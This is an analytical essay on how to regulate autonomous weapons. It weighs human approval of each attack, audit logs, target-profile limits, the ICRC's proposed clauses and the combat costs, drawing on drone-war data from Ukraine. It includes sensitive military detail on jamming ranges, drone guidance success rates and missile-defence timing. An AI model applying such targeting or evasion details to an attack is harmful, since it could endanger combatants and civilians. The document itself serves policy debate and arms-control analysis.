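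The usual reply is that commanders remain answerable for their own decisions. An officer who launches the truck-hunting drone over a crowded road can be guilty of an indiscriminate attack, and the court need not treat the drone as a subordinate. The GGE draft likewise states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must be able to investigate incidents. The reply works well for weapons that match targets to a profile people wrote, because someone chose the profile, the area and the time. Sparrow, however, was writing about machines that make choices their users cannot predict. Launching such a machine among civilians could be reckless, but prosecutors would have to prove what the commander knew about the risk.

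Human approval means that a named person has considered the specific target and can explain the decision. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, and he could say exactly what he had relied on, whereas the commander of a drone that struck an hour after launch could explain only the launch. Approval does not guarantee that someone is guilty of a crime, because criminal law generally requires intent or recklessness. An honest mistake by a careful officer is usually not a war crime, whether or not software was involved.

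Approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a system he or she barely controlled, much as part of a car absorbs a crash. A lieutenant with 20 seconds to check each name would likely be blamed this way. If an army sets a pace too fast for anyone to check targets properly, investigators should also look at whoever set it.

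### What logs can prove

An army could show that a person decided on an attack by keeping the paired records that Altmann and Gubrud proposed, one at the control station and one on the weapon, and adding the weapon's final image of the target. If that image shows the truck that was on the operator's screen, and the approval came before the strike, a person authorised the attack on that truck. The image would also reveal whether the drone had lost track of the approved truck in the wood and struck a different one.

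Records of when a system proposed a target and when the operator approved it cannot show whether the operator thought about the decision. An operator who studied the image for five minutes and one who left the room for five minutes leave the same gap between proposal and approval. Very short gaps are more informative. If an officer approved 60 targets, one every 20 seconds, an investigator should not accept log entries saying "reviewed" as evidence that the officer weighed the likely harm to civilians each time.

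Rejections are better evidence than approvals that reviewers are checking the software's proposals. If 10% of the proposals are wrong in testing, a reviewer who catches nearly all the wrong ones should reject about one in ten. A unit that approves everything is either receiving much better proposals than in testing or not checking them. However, commanders who know that investigators count rejections could order staff to reject a few proposals at random, so investigators would also need to see which proposals staff rejected.

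The best test would be to insert target proposals known to be wrong among the real ones. Airports check their baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. An army could insert a school bus among the trucks and record how often reviewers approve it, as long as its network reliably prevented those approvals from reaching a weapon. This would directly measure how often reviewers catch errors under normal working conditions.

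All these checks require access that outsiders seldom get. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a defence technology outlet, that the Pentagon could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) found the Pentagon still "largely unforthcoming". Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

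The Senate committee's draft would help investigators inside the American system. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to record target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. A military court or a congressional committee with security clearance could use this information to reconstruct an attack.

Foreign governments would have much less evidence. They could use the hashes in Altmann and Gubrud's scheme to check that an army had not altered its logs, but not to check that the officer named in a log had time to refuse.

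## Restricting weapons to defined targets

A drone that needs a person's approval cannot attack once jamming has cut its link, which is when armies most want it to act alone. The third option lets the drone attack without approval, but only against certain kinds of target, in a certain place and for a limited time. The commander doesn't know which object the drone will strike, but if the limits work, every object it could strike is a lawful target.

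### How a target profile works

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) contrasts weapons that a person aims at a particular place at a particular time, such as rifles and bombs, with weapons that a person sets to attack a kind of target. Designers must translate "enemy tank" into sensor readings because software has no concept of one. Many landmines respond to weight, some torpedoes to a ship's sound, some anti-missile systems to a radar signature, and some anti-tank munitions to a patch of heat with a certain shape.

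The conditions that trigger a weapon never match its intended targets exactly. A mine that explodes under more than 10 kilograms is meant for soldiers, but children and goats can also set it off. If the threshold is raised to 150 kilograms, most people can walk over the mine safely, but a tractor will still set it off.

The designers of the truck-hunting drone could require several sensor readings at once, such as the outline of a six-wheeled truck, a hot engine and movement towards the front. Each added condition excludes some civilian vehicles but also some military ones, such as a supply truck parked with a cold engine. Article 36 accepts that narrow profiles miss more real targets. Cruder profiles match more things that are not military targets, so the army has to control more tightly where it uses them.

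A commander needs to know everything that matches a weapon's target profile, including unintended targets. Suppose a weapon responds to the heat of vehicle engines, but was tested only on armoured vehicles. The testers might report that it attacks armoured vehicles, and a commander relying on this could send it over a road full of delivery vans without knowing that it could attack them too. A useful report would list both the civilian and military objects that triggered the weapon.

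Some participants in the Geneva talks have suggested adding profiles of objects that a weapon should not attack, so that it would hold fire if it detected an ambulance. The group Article 36 is wary of this. The law requires attackers to presume that a doubtful object is civilian, but the software would spare only objects it recognised, and many ambulances are ordinary vans with markings that are hard to see at dusk. Commanders might also trust the filter and launch weapons into places they know little about. The group is more open to a simpler version, in which a ship's missile defence stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. It suggests that commanders estimate civilian harm as if the weapon had no such filter. This seems sensible, because the filter can then save lives without encouraging more attacks.

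### The five limits

A restriction combines limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of attacks and the setting. An army might allow the drone to attack:

- only tanks of two named models
- only inside a strip of farmland three kilometres long
- only for 30 minutes after launch
- only once
- only while there are no civilians in the strip

The drone in this example no longer targets trucks, because a truck's status can change without its appearance changing. Limits on area and duration reduce how much the commander has to know about the ground and how long that knowledge must stay accurate. The limit on the number of attacks restricts how many times the drone can repeat a mistake, and the limit on setting reduces how many people a mistake could harm.

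Governments have discussed most of these limits for years. According to Digital Watch, the 2023 report of the GGE on LAWS said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The group's December 2025 draft added the number of engagements and called for a defined perimeter. The ICRC wants all five limits, and also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off wherever feasible. Where this is not feasible, the ICRC would require the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

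Strict limits on one aspect of a weapon's use can make up for loose limits on another. A ship's defensive gun can stay switched on for hours because hardly anything except a missile flies at a ship at such high speed. A weapon that searches for vehicles on land needs a much shorter period, so a treaty could hardly set one time limit for every weapon. Article 36 thought that numerical caps on strikes or explosive power would probably be arbitrary, and preferred to require commanders to set limits that let them meet their legal duties. That leaves much to the commander's discretion, whereas a limit on the type of target is easier to write as a fixed rule.

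The absence of civilians is the hardest condition to guarantee on land. CCW rules require armies to place certain landmines inside a marked perimeter that has fences or other barriers and is monitored by soldiers. But fences fall down and the soldiers may have to flee, and the arrangement shifts some of the burden onto civilians, who have to stay away. Some civilians may also remain after an evacuation order.

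### Machines against machines

The best-known version of this idea comes from John Canning's 2006 paper, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*. Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, wanted to make autonomous weapons easier to use. At the time, each armed drone had its own operator to prevent accidental killings. Canning called this practice a "performance- and cost-killer" for anyone who wanted large numbers of drones.

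Canning proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". Drones would find and destroy the enemy's weapons automatically, which he compared to aiming at the archer's bow or arrow instead of the archer. If the army needed to attack people, for instance to disable a headquarters, an operator would take control of the drone. Canning also wanted the drones to carry non-lethal devices that would persuade soldiers to abandon their weapons, so that they could survive when the drones destroyed those weapons.

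The law did not require this restraint. Canning quoted a US Air Force lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who said that an army could often target either the person holding a gun or the gun itself, and "legally there's no difference". Canning saw the restriction as a way to overcome political and legal objections so that the Navy could deploy more autonomous weapons. The ICRC now proposes almost the same restriction, but with the aim of reducing the number of these weapons.

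Canning's proposal works poorly for small weapons. A rifle is a machine in his sense, but someone is usually holding it, so an army could claim that its drone targets rifles and still kill every soldier who carries one. To separate targeting machines from targeting people, a rule has to treat a hand-held weapon as a sign that a person is present.

### Weapons that already work this way

Canning cited several American weapons that already attacked objects without an operator choosing each one. CNAS (2021) describes how the US military automated engagements gradually, starting with tasks such as tracking targets and timing the shot, and eventually fielded weapons that automate all of these tasks. The table includes three of Canning's examples, along with the Israeli Harpy and BONUS, a Franco-Swedish artillery shell.

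| Weapon | What its sensors must detect | Where it searches | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx naval gun | A fast object on radar closing on the ship | The air close to the ship | While the crew leaves it in automatic mode |
| CAPTOR naval mine, retired in 2000 | The sound of a submarine | The water around the mine | Months |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile, retired in the 1990s | A ship's radar signals, then its radar echo | The sea around the ship's expected position | Minutes |
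| Harpy loitering munition | Radar signals that match its library | An area set before launch | Hours |
| BONUS artillery shell | The heat and outline of an armoured vehicle | A patch of ground below | Seconds |

The BONUS artillery shell comes closest to having all five limits built in. The gunner fires it at a place where he expects armoured vehicles. The shell opens in the air and releases two submunitions, which spin as they fall and scan the ground below. Each fires at a vehicle that matches its target profile, or destroys itself if it finds none. The gunner does not choose the vehicle, but his information about the area is only as old as the shell's flight time.

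An anti-ship missile can distinguish targets with much less capable sensors in an empty ocean than in a shipping lane. The anti-ship Tomahawk flew to an area near the ship's expected position, then weaved from side to side, listening for enemy radar and using its own radar to lock on to a ship. In the same presentation, Canning asked how a weapon tells a cruise ship from a warship. He quoted the US Navy's legal handbook, which allowed such missiles only if their sensors or outside data were good enough to distinguish targets effectively.

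Restricting weapons to attacking objects doesn't prevent every fatal error. The Patriot missile system, which Canning also cited, attacked only aircraft and missiles, as he recommended, but it still killed three allied airmen in 2003.

The ICRC reports that armies today use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out, that many are fixed in place, and that a person supervises almost all of them in real time. It also sees these limits loosening, with armies buying more loitering munitions for offensive use, against more kinds of target and in more places.

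### The cluster-munition exemption

States have already written limits of this kind into a treaty. In Dublin, the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) banned munitions that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempted a munition that has all of the following characteristics:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
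- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it permanently inoperable when a part such as the battery runs out

BONUS qualifies, with two heavy submunitions that search for vehicles. The American CBU-105 finds targets with similar sensors, but it is illegal for parties to the convention, mainly because it scatters 40 small warheads over a wider area.

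Most of the conditions are easy to check. An inspector can count the submunitions, weigh them and take one apart to look for the self-destruction mechanism. National lawmakers can copy the conditions almost word for word, as Canada's statute does. Only one condition, "designed to detect and engage", concerns target selection, and it depends on what the designers intended.

The precedent is limited because the drafters were trying to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and unexploded submunitions, not to decide whether a sensor may choose a target. The exemption also does not specify what kind of object the submunition may attack or where an army may use it. However, the ICRC notes that legal commentators take "object" to indicate vehicles and equipment, not people. It also cites a 1907 convention under which certain naval mines had to become harmless once their users lost control of them.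 A drone that shuts down after its 30 minutes would follow the same principle.

### Forty vehicles an hour

A hypothetical example shows the effect of the limits. Suppose 40 civilian vehicles an hour cross the area a drone is searching, and 1% of them match its target profile by mistake. The expected number of wrong matches is the number of vehicles per hour times the hours searched times the share that wrongly match. The last column assumes that each vehicle's chance of matching is independent of the others.

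| Share of civilian vehicles that match | Search time | Civilian vehicles | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 hours | 240 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 1% | Half an hour | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 6 hours | 240 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 0.1% | Half an hour | 20 | 0.02 | 2% |

Cutting the search from six hours to half an hour helps slightly more than making the profile ten times stricter. It is also more dependable, because a timer works the same in any weather, while the 1% figure comes from tests and may not hold on a different road. Reducing the search area has a similar effect to shortening the search if it excludes some of the traffic.

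A drone with one warhead can strike only one vehicle, so on the six-hour mission it would probably hit a civilian vehicle unless a real target arrived first. Ten drones sent over the same road would share the same errors, and several might dive at the same van, so the risk would not simply be ten times as high.

Even the best row is not negligible. An army that flew 500 such missions would expect ten wrong matches.

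The calculation also leaves out much of what the law requires a commander to consider. It counts vehicles, so a bus with 40 passengers counts the same as a car with one. It omits people near a real target, who may die when the drone correctly strikes a tank, and the size of the warhead, which determines how many of them are in danger. Traffic may also rise to 400 vehicles an hour if a nearby town starts to evacuate, and many may be trucks of the kind the software misidentifies as military. Finally, the stricter profile will miss some real targets, so the army may send more drones or leave them up for longer, which would cancel part of the gain.

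### The ICRC's two clauses

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the GGE to add two provisions to its draft. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have a target profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons". The second would restrict the use of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

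The first clause follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine, which a person also triggers by presence, proximity or contact. The addition about profiles matters because modern weapons can recognise people indirectly. The ban would cover a drone that homes in on a soldier's phone or looks for a uniform and, on a natural reading, one that looks for rifles. It would not cover a drone that attacks tanks, although it kills the crew, because its profile represents the tank.

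The second clause is stricter than the December draft, which would have restricted use to "military objects", a phrase the GGE later dropped. That phrase has no settled legal meaning and could have covered a bus that an army had requisitioned that morning. The ICRC's wording excludes the bus, as well as a hotel that houses troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. An army may lawfully attack such objects at certain times, but a sensor cannot detect when.

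The ICRC's main reason for the first clause is that whether a person is protected can change in seconds, as with the soldier who climbed out of the trench at 14:10. The ICRC also warns that police and security forces might use the weapons once armies had developed them, although human rights law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists could also acquire or modify them. A drone that recognises people would be far more useful to all these groups than one that recognises only warships.

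Article 36 adds the moral argument that a weapon which targets people, whether soldiers or civilians, reduces them to data points and kills them for having certain measurable features. It also expects some governments to claim that age and sex are good enough signs of a fighter. It notes that the United States, in its casualty counts, reportedly treated men of military age near a drone strike as combatants, and asks what would stop an army from using the same assumption to select targets.

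Neither of the two clauses is enough without the other. A ban on targeting people would still let the original drone hunt trucks on a busy road and kill the families inside. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports the ban but says it is not sufficient by itself. If states adopted only the second clause, armies could argue that a rifle is a military objective by nature and target the people who carry rifles.

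### Objections and replies

One objection is that the line between targeting people and targeting machines is artificial, because soldiers die inside tanks and warships, and the law allows an army to attack soldiers directly. Canning conceded that people would still die "as a secondary consequence". The best reply is that soldiers who no longer want to fight can leave their tank, and a drone that searches for tanks will not follow them. An infantryman cannot escape an anti-personnel weapon this way, because it detects his body. This reply gives a practical reason for the line, but anyone who objects to machines killing people at all will find it too weak, since the drone gives no warning and most crews will still be inside when it strikes.

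Military critics object to restrictions more generally. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired American general, considers most of them well intentioned but often ill informed, and thinks they would probably weaken national security and lead to deaths. The ICRC replies that its proposals follow present practice, in which armies use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships. It adds that earlier bans on anti-personnel weapons did not stop armies from developing anti-vehicle mines or anti-equipment lasers. This is a good answer for navies and air-defence units, but it is less convincing for an army that plans to stop infantry assaults with autonomous drones, because the clauses would forbid those drones.

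Critics can also object that the clauses forbid some lawful attacks. For example, an autonomous weapon could lawfully strike soldiers who are assaulting across an empty field and show no sign of surrender. The ICRC claims that it is hard to imagine realistic combat without a significant risk of violations, not that every such attack would be illegal. It argues that weapons treaties have often gone further than the general rules because states weighed a weapon's military value against its dangers. States that adopt the clauses would therefore be making a new rule as well as clarifying an old one, which gives states that want the weapons a reason to refuse.

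The phrase "by nature" still poses a drafting problem. The ICRC says that objectives that are military by nature generally include weapons, military radars and typical military vehicles such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. It doesn't say whether they include army supply trucks. A purpose-built military truck might qualify while the army owns it, but a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed would not. States could solve most of this problem by attaching to the treaty a list of permitted target types that excludes trucks.

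### Hard cases

The bus that carried troops an hour ago is the easiest case. Buses are not military objectives by nature, so no lawful target profile could include them, and the weapon would not attack the bus unless its software mistook it for something else. An army that sees troops board a bus can still attack it while they are on board, as long as a person makes the decision.

A tank whose crew is surrendering is a much harder case. If the crew is standing beside the tank with raised hands when the drone arrives, the tank still matches the target profile. The law forbids attacking the crew, but the drone is aiming at the tank, and the proportionality rule mentions only harm to civilians, so it doesn't clearly protect them. The definition of a military objective may help. According to the ICRC, even a tank counts as one only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the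 time, and an attacker gains little by destroying a tank it is about to capture. The drone cannot recognize the surrender, but a short search time reduces the risk, as does a link that lets someone call off the attack. A commander should also not launch the drone at a unit that has begun to surrender.

Some radars serve both military and civilian users. If an air force takes data from a civil air-traffic radar, the radar may become a military objective by use, and the second clause would bar autonomous weapons from attacking it. But an air-defence radar that also guides civil flights is military by nature, so the clause would permit the attack. Proportionality would still apply, and it covers indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee, such as an airliner losing guidance in bad weather. A weapon like the Harpy detects only the radar's signals, so it cannot determine who relies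 on the radar. Planners would have to remove that type of radar from the weapon's library, wait until the airspace is closed, or leave the attack to a pilot.

A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back does not fit the categories well, because the gun is military by nature but the truck is a civilian vehicle in military use. A target profile based on the gun might also match a truck carrying pipes or a drilling rig, and a fighter can unbolt the gun in minutes. The cautious reading would exclude pickups altogether. An army fighting an armed group that owns no tanks would then have few targets for its autonomous weapons and would need a person's approval for almost every attack.

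Limiting target types does not help with decoys, because the enemy builds a decoy to match the target profile. Limiting the setting in which weapons are used helps more, since a decoy in an empty field endangers nobody. An enemy could also use decoys to cause civilian deaths deliberately, for example by putting a transmitter that imitates a military radar on the roof of an apartment block. Canning warned that political support could disappear almost instantly if an enemy tricked the weapons into killing the wrong people. He wanted the weapons to record their sensor data and send it back as proof, but a jammed drone could not send it.

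### Changing the profile overnight

A pressure mine's target profile is set by a spring installed at the factory, yet governments have argued for years about anti-vehicle mines with fuzes so sensitive that a person could set them off. In a drone, the profile is a file. If the file contained only two models of tank, a technician could add pickups to it across a whole fleet overnight, without changing how the drones look.

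Article 36 would allow changes between missions if the army had approved each profile for that weapon and the commander understood it. It suggests prohibiting weapons that create or alter their own profiles during use. An army that wants to comply could design its drones to accept only profiles digitally signed by the office responsible for legal reviews. It could also store a hash of the profile used on each mission, along with the attack records that Altmann and Gubrud proposed. Neither measure would stop a government that decided to cheat, because it would hold the keys.

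Physical limits are harder to change quickly than software. A munition that carries only a radar receiver cannot detect infantry, whatever file a technician loads, while a drone with a good camera can search for almost any target. A small battery also limits how long and how far a drone can search. States could therefore let weapons search for longer if their sensors cannot detect people, and impose the strictest limits on those with cameras. A limit on the search area can fail if the enemy sends false satellite navigation signals, because a drone that relies on them may leave its permitted area without detecting the error.

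The enemy will also adapt to the limits. A commander who knows the drones avoid civilians can park his tanks beside an apartment block. Using civilians as a shield is illegal, but it would help protect the tanks. He could also cover a tank with panels to make it look like a truck, so that a drone with a strict profile would ignore it. The attacking army would then be tempted to loosen the profile. In the example above, going from 0.1% back to 1% means ten times as many wrong matches.

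Foreign investigators could rarely prove a breach from a single strike. If they find a burnt-out pickup, the army may have used a forbidden target profile, the software may have mistaken the pickup for a tank, or a pilot may have chosen it. Investigators could learn more from many strikes. If a weapon supposedly attacked only tanks, it would be difficult to explain 200 destroyed pickups in a month, and hardly any tanks, as honest errors. This comparison works only if the army has declared which types of target each weapon may attack and investigators can rule out that pilots were flying the drones.

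## What each option would cost in combat

Every restriction stops a weapon from attacking some targets that an army could lawfully destroy. Supporters of autonomous weapons think armies would lose a lot, because autonomy offers four advantages: the weapons work when jamming cuts their communication links, react faster than people, need few operators, and keep soldiers out of danger. The table shows how much of each advantage an army would lose under each option. "Halt" there means a ban on all autonomous weapons, including defensive guns.

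| Advantage | Halting development | A human decision on each attack | Defined targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works despite jamming | Partly lost: a drone can still finish an attack that a person chose | Partly lost, for the same reason | Kept for permitted targets |
| Reacts faster than people | Lost, even against incoming missiles | Lost where there are only seconds to act | Kept against incoming missiles |
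| Needs few operators | Partly lost | Partly lost | Mostly kept |
| Keeps soldiers out of danger | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |

The last row is the same throughout because soldiers are safer when the vehicle has no crew, whether a person or software makes the decisions. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. People steered all the machines remotely. When Ukraine later captured a position in the same way, none of the AI software in use handled a whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Autonomy would still protect operators somewhat better, since a pilot who needs a radio link often has to be within range of enemy fire.

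### Jamming and the fibre-optic alternative

The war in Ukraine provides most of the evidence on jamming. The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot steers by the video it sends back. A jammer uses radio noise to disrupt the link between pilot and drone. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle out to 200 or 300 metres, and larger ones that cover whole areas. Hills can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones.

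Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, flew with a Ukrainian drone team for six months from late 2024 and came away disillusioned, partly because ordinary FPV drones were easy to jam. Axe (2026) quotes him in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* and argues that software guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem.

Nobody has published a reliable count of drone losses. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) puts Ukraine's losses at roughly 10,000 drones a month from jamming and other causes. That seems too low, because Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, or about 165,000 a month, and its soldiers say that most FPV attacks fail. The figure may be out of date, since RUSI, a British defence think tank, had already published it in 2023.

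Both armies also get around jamming with fibre-optic drones, which unroll a thin cable behind them and let the pilot see the target until impact. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) estimates that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones now use such cables. The figures are rough and the source is weak, but if they are close to right, a large part of both fleets already resists jamming while a human decides on each attack.

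The cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). It also cannot reach a supply road 100 kilometres behind the front. Still, both armies preferred it to software in 2024 and early 2025. National Security Journal reports that machine vision performed so inconsistently at the front that developers turned to cables.

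### How many drones it takes to hit a target

The best-known figures on software guidance come from CSIS and cover what Ukrainian soldiers call last-mile navigation, in which a small computer on the drone takes over for the final approach. If each attempt is independent, the average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the success rate.

| Type of mission | Success rate | Drones per hit |
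|---|---|---|
| Typical cheap FPV drone, according to frontline operators | 10–15% | 7 to 10 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2 to 3 |
| General range without guidance | 10–20% | 5 to 10 |
| With guidance on the final approach | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

An army could therefore do with 100,000 guided drones what might otherwise take 350,000 to 800,000. CSIS's own estimate is that guidance reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

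These numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and companies that make the equipment. The companies want to sell guidance modules, and the army wants allies to pay for more of them. Bondar is a former adviser to Kyiv, according to Breaking Defense (2025). CSIS says that people from several organisations agreed on the figures, but those people may have been repeating the same estimate to one another. Nobody has published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Crews may also save their guided drones for clear days and easy targets.

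The figures are also slightly inconsistent. CSIS says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is true only if about 20% of unguided strikes succeed. If only 10% do, guidance would make success seven or eight times more likely. For a highly skilled pilot, the improvement would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making up for poor flying. That matters a great deal to an army short of pilots, because soldiers can learn to use the guided drones in half an hour to a day.

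A "success" also does not always destroy the tank. Operators expect the drone to land within a reasonable distance of the chosen point, so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the thin armour at the back. Some tanks will therefore need a second drone.

Later reports are mixed. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) says that many manufacturers rushed out AI targeting systems, not all of which worked. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes one of the leading modules, told the magazine that the industry needs standard benchmarks to measure performance in battle.

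Price is no longer a good reason to do without guidance. The Fourth Law's cheapest module costs $150, a modest addition to a drone worth several hundred dollars. Guidance used to triple the price, and one person quoted in National Security Journal would rather have three standard drones than one with AI on board. At a success rate of 15%, three standard drones have a 39% chance of at least one hit, so a guided drone at triple the price would have to do better than that. Even if the true rate for guided drones were only half what CSIS reports, one guided drone would be about as likely to score a hit as three standard drones.

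The advantage may not last. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives Ukrainian army data on GMLRS, an American rocket that steers partly by satellite. Nearly 70% of these rockets hit their targets in 2022, about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025, after the Russians had learned to jam and intercept them. A hit that took fewer than two rockets in 2022 therefore often took about 12 in 2025. A drone that steers by camera can still see its target through radio jamming, but smoke, netting, decoys and shotguns all work against it. Accurate drones also do not win a war by themselves. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* notes that Ukraine was still slowly losing ground in 2025 despite being a world leader in using them.

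### What survives when a person picks the target

The success rate of 70 to 80% is for drones whose targets a person has confirmed. CSIS defines last-mile navigation as starting once the drone is within visual range and the operator has confirmed the target. A government could therefore require a person to choose every target and still keep all of this measured gain, if it accepted a lock made before the link failed as that person's decision.

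NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot selected a moving car on his screen, and a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. He let go of the controls and the drone followed the car by itself. The software handles about the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away needs 36 seconds. A portable jammer covers only 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot can decide before the jamming starts, and the drone hits less than a minute after he decides.

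Jamming further out is a harder problem, but some drones can cross a jammed zone without choosing a target. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through. The pilot then takes over again and looks for a target.

Russia's most numerous guided drones work on the same principle. The Molniya, an aircraft of foam and plywood, locks onto an object its operator has marked and keeps flying toward it if the signal fails. Bondar reports about 2,200 launches of its second version in September 2025, compared with 400 of the Lancet, a much more refined munition. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each and a Lancet about $50,000.

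Long-range attacks on fixed targets also lose little, because a person can choose the target days ahead and leave navigation to the software. The Ukrainian Lyutyi drone, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, flies routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. One operator said he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, written by analysts. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains that such drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images.

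Requiring a human decision loses hits mainly when the target moves and the link fails before anyone has seen it, as with the truck-hunting drone. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, and 20 of them lose contact before a pilot can pick a truck. If the other 80 succeed three times out of four, they score 60 hits. Letting the 20 lost drones choose their own targets would add at most 15 hits if they did equally well. If 60 drones lost contact early, the pilots would score only 30 hits, and autonomy could add up to 45. The number of hits lost by requiring a human decision therefore depends mostly on how many drones lose contact too early, and neither army has published that number.

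Fifteen and 45 are upper limits because finding and recognising a truck is harder than following one that a person has pointed out. Some of the additional hits would also be on the wrong trucks.

The Ukrainian campaign against Russian supply convoys, which began in spring 2026, suggests that armies can achieve a lot without letting weapons choose their own targets. Axe describes drones striking convoys throughout a zone about 150 miles (240 kilometres) deep, and thinks the campaign may prove decisive. He and The Strategist credit software that guides the drone to its target when it loses contact with its operator. Neither says that the drones chose the trucks. About a year earlier, Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit a moving truck, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

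Russia may already have gone further with the V2U, a small attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Bondar thinks it is probably the first fully autonomous weapon in the war. It runs an image-recognition program on a commercial Nvidia computer to search for vehicles, infrastructure and people. Examples that the Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication, so no pilot could control them in flight and there was no control signal to jam.

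In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked. Bondar takes this as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves. However, V2Us recovered that June and July still carried mobile-phone modems, so an operator may have been involved in May. Bondar reports that the Russians keep developing the V2U despite the civilian casualties it has caused. There is no published success rate, so the military value of letting drones choose their own targets in Ukraine is largely guesswork.

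### Seconds to stop a missile

Missile defence is the strongest case for letting a machine fire without human approval. A sea-skimming missile stays below the horizon until it is close. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. The table shows how long the crew then has to respond.

| Missile | Speed | From first sight to impact | Over the last 1.5 km |
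|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic | 300 metres a second | 92 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Supersonic | 850 metres a second | 32 seconds | Less than 2 seconds |

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to stop the supersonic missile while it is still 8 kilometres away. It reaches that point in 23 seconds. If the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm the detection and the interceptor needs 8 to fly out, the crew has 10 seconds to decide. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2024 that captains in the Red Sea had a similar amount of time, 9 to 15 seconds, to decide whether to shoot at a ballistic missile fired from Yemen.

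A trained crew can therefore approve an engagement with one missile at long range. If ten missiles arrive together, the captain has about a second for each. Nobody has time to approve fire from a gun like the Phalanx, which engages missiles in their final kilometre or two. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship, roughly five seconds away.

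Land forces have even less time to react. If a soldier fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a tank from 100 metres away and the grenade travels at 300 metres a second, the tank's protection system has a third of a second to stop it.

Leaving such a gun switched off can also lead to deaths. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby, and a lookout saw the first missile only seconds before it struck. The gun might not have saved the ship even in automatic mode, because it stood at the stern and the missiles came from nearer the bow. But a rule requiring approval for each shot would have made it useless in any case.

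The navy would lose little by limiting the gun to incoming missiles, since hardly anything else flies at a ship that fast. It could no longer leave the gun on automatic against slow aircraft and small boats, but a person usually has time to look at those targets.

Slow attack drones are harder to fit into such a rule. A Shahed, the propeller-driven drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, flies at about 50 metres a second. Defenders who see it 10 kilometres away have more than three minutes, enough time to approve one shot but not a hundred. An automatic defence would help against a mass attack, but a Shahed can resemble a light aircraft on radar, so the air force would have to close the airspace first, as Ukraine has done since 2022.

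### How many drones one person can run

Ukraine's army is much smaller than Russia's, and its leaders told CSIS that replacing soldiers with machines was an existential necessity. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, is working towards a drone that takes off, flies to a point on a map, bombs a target there and returns in complete radio silence. One person could then launch every drone the unit had.

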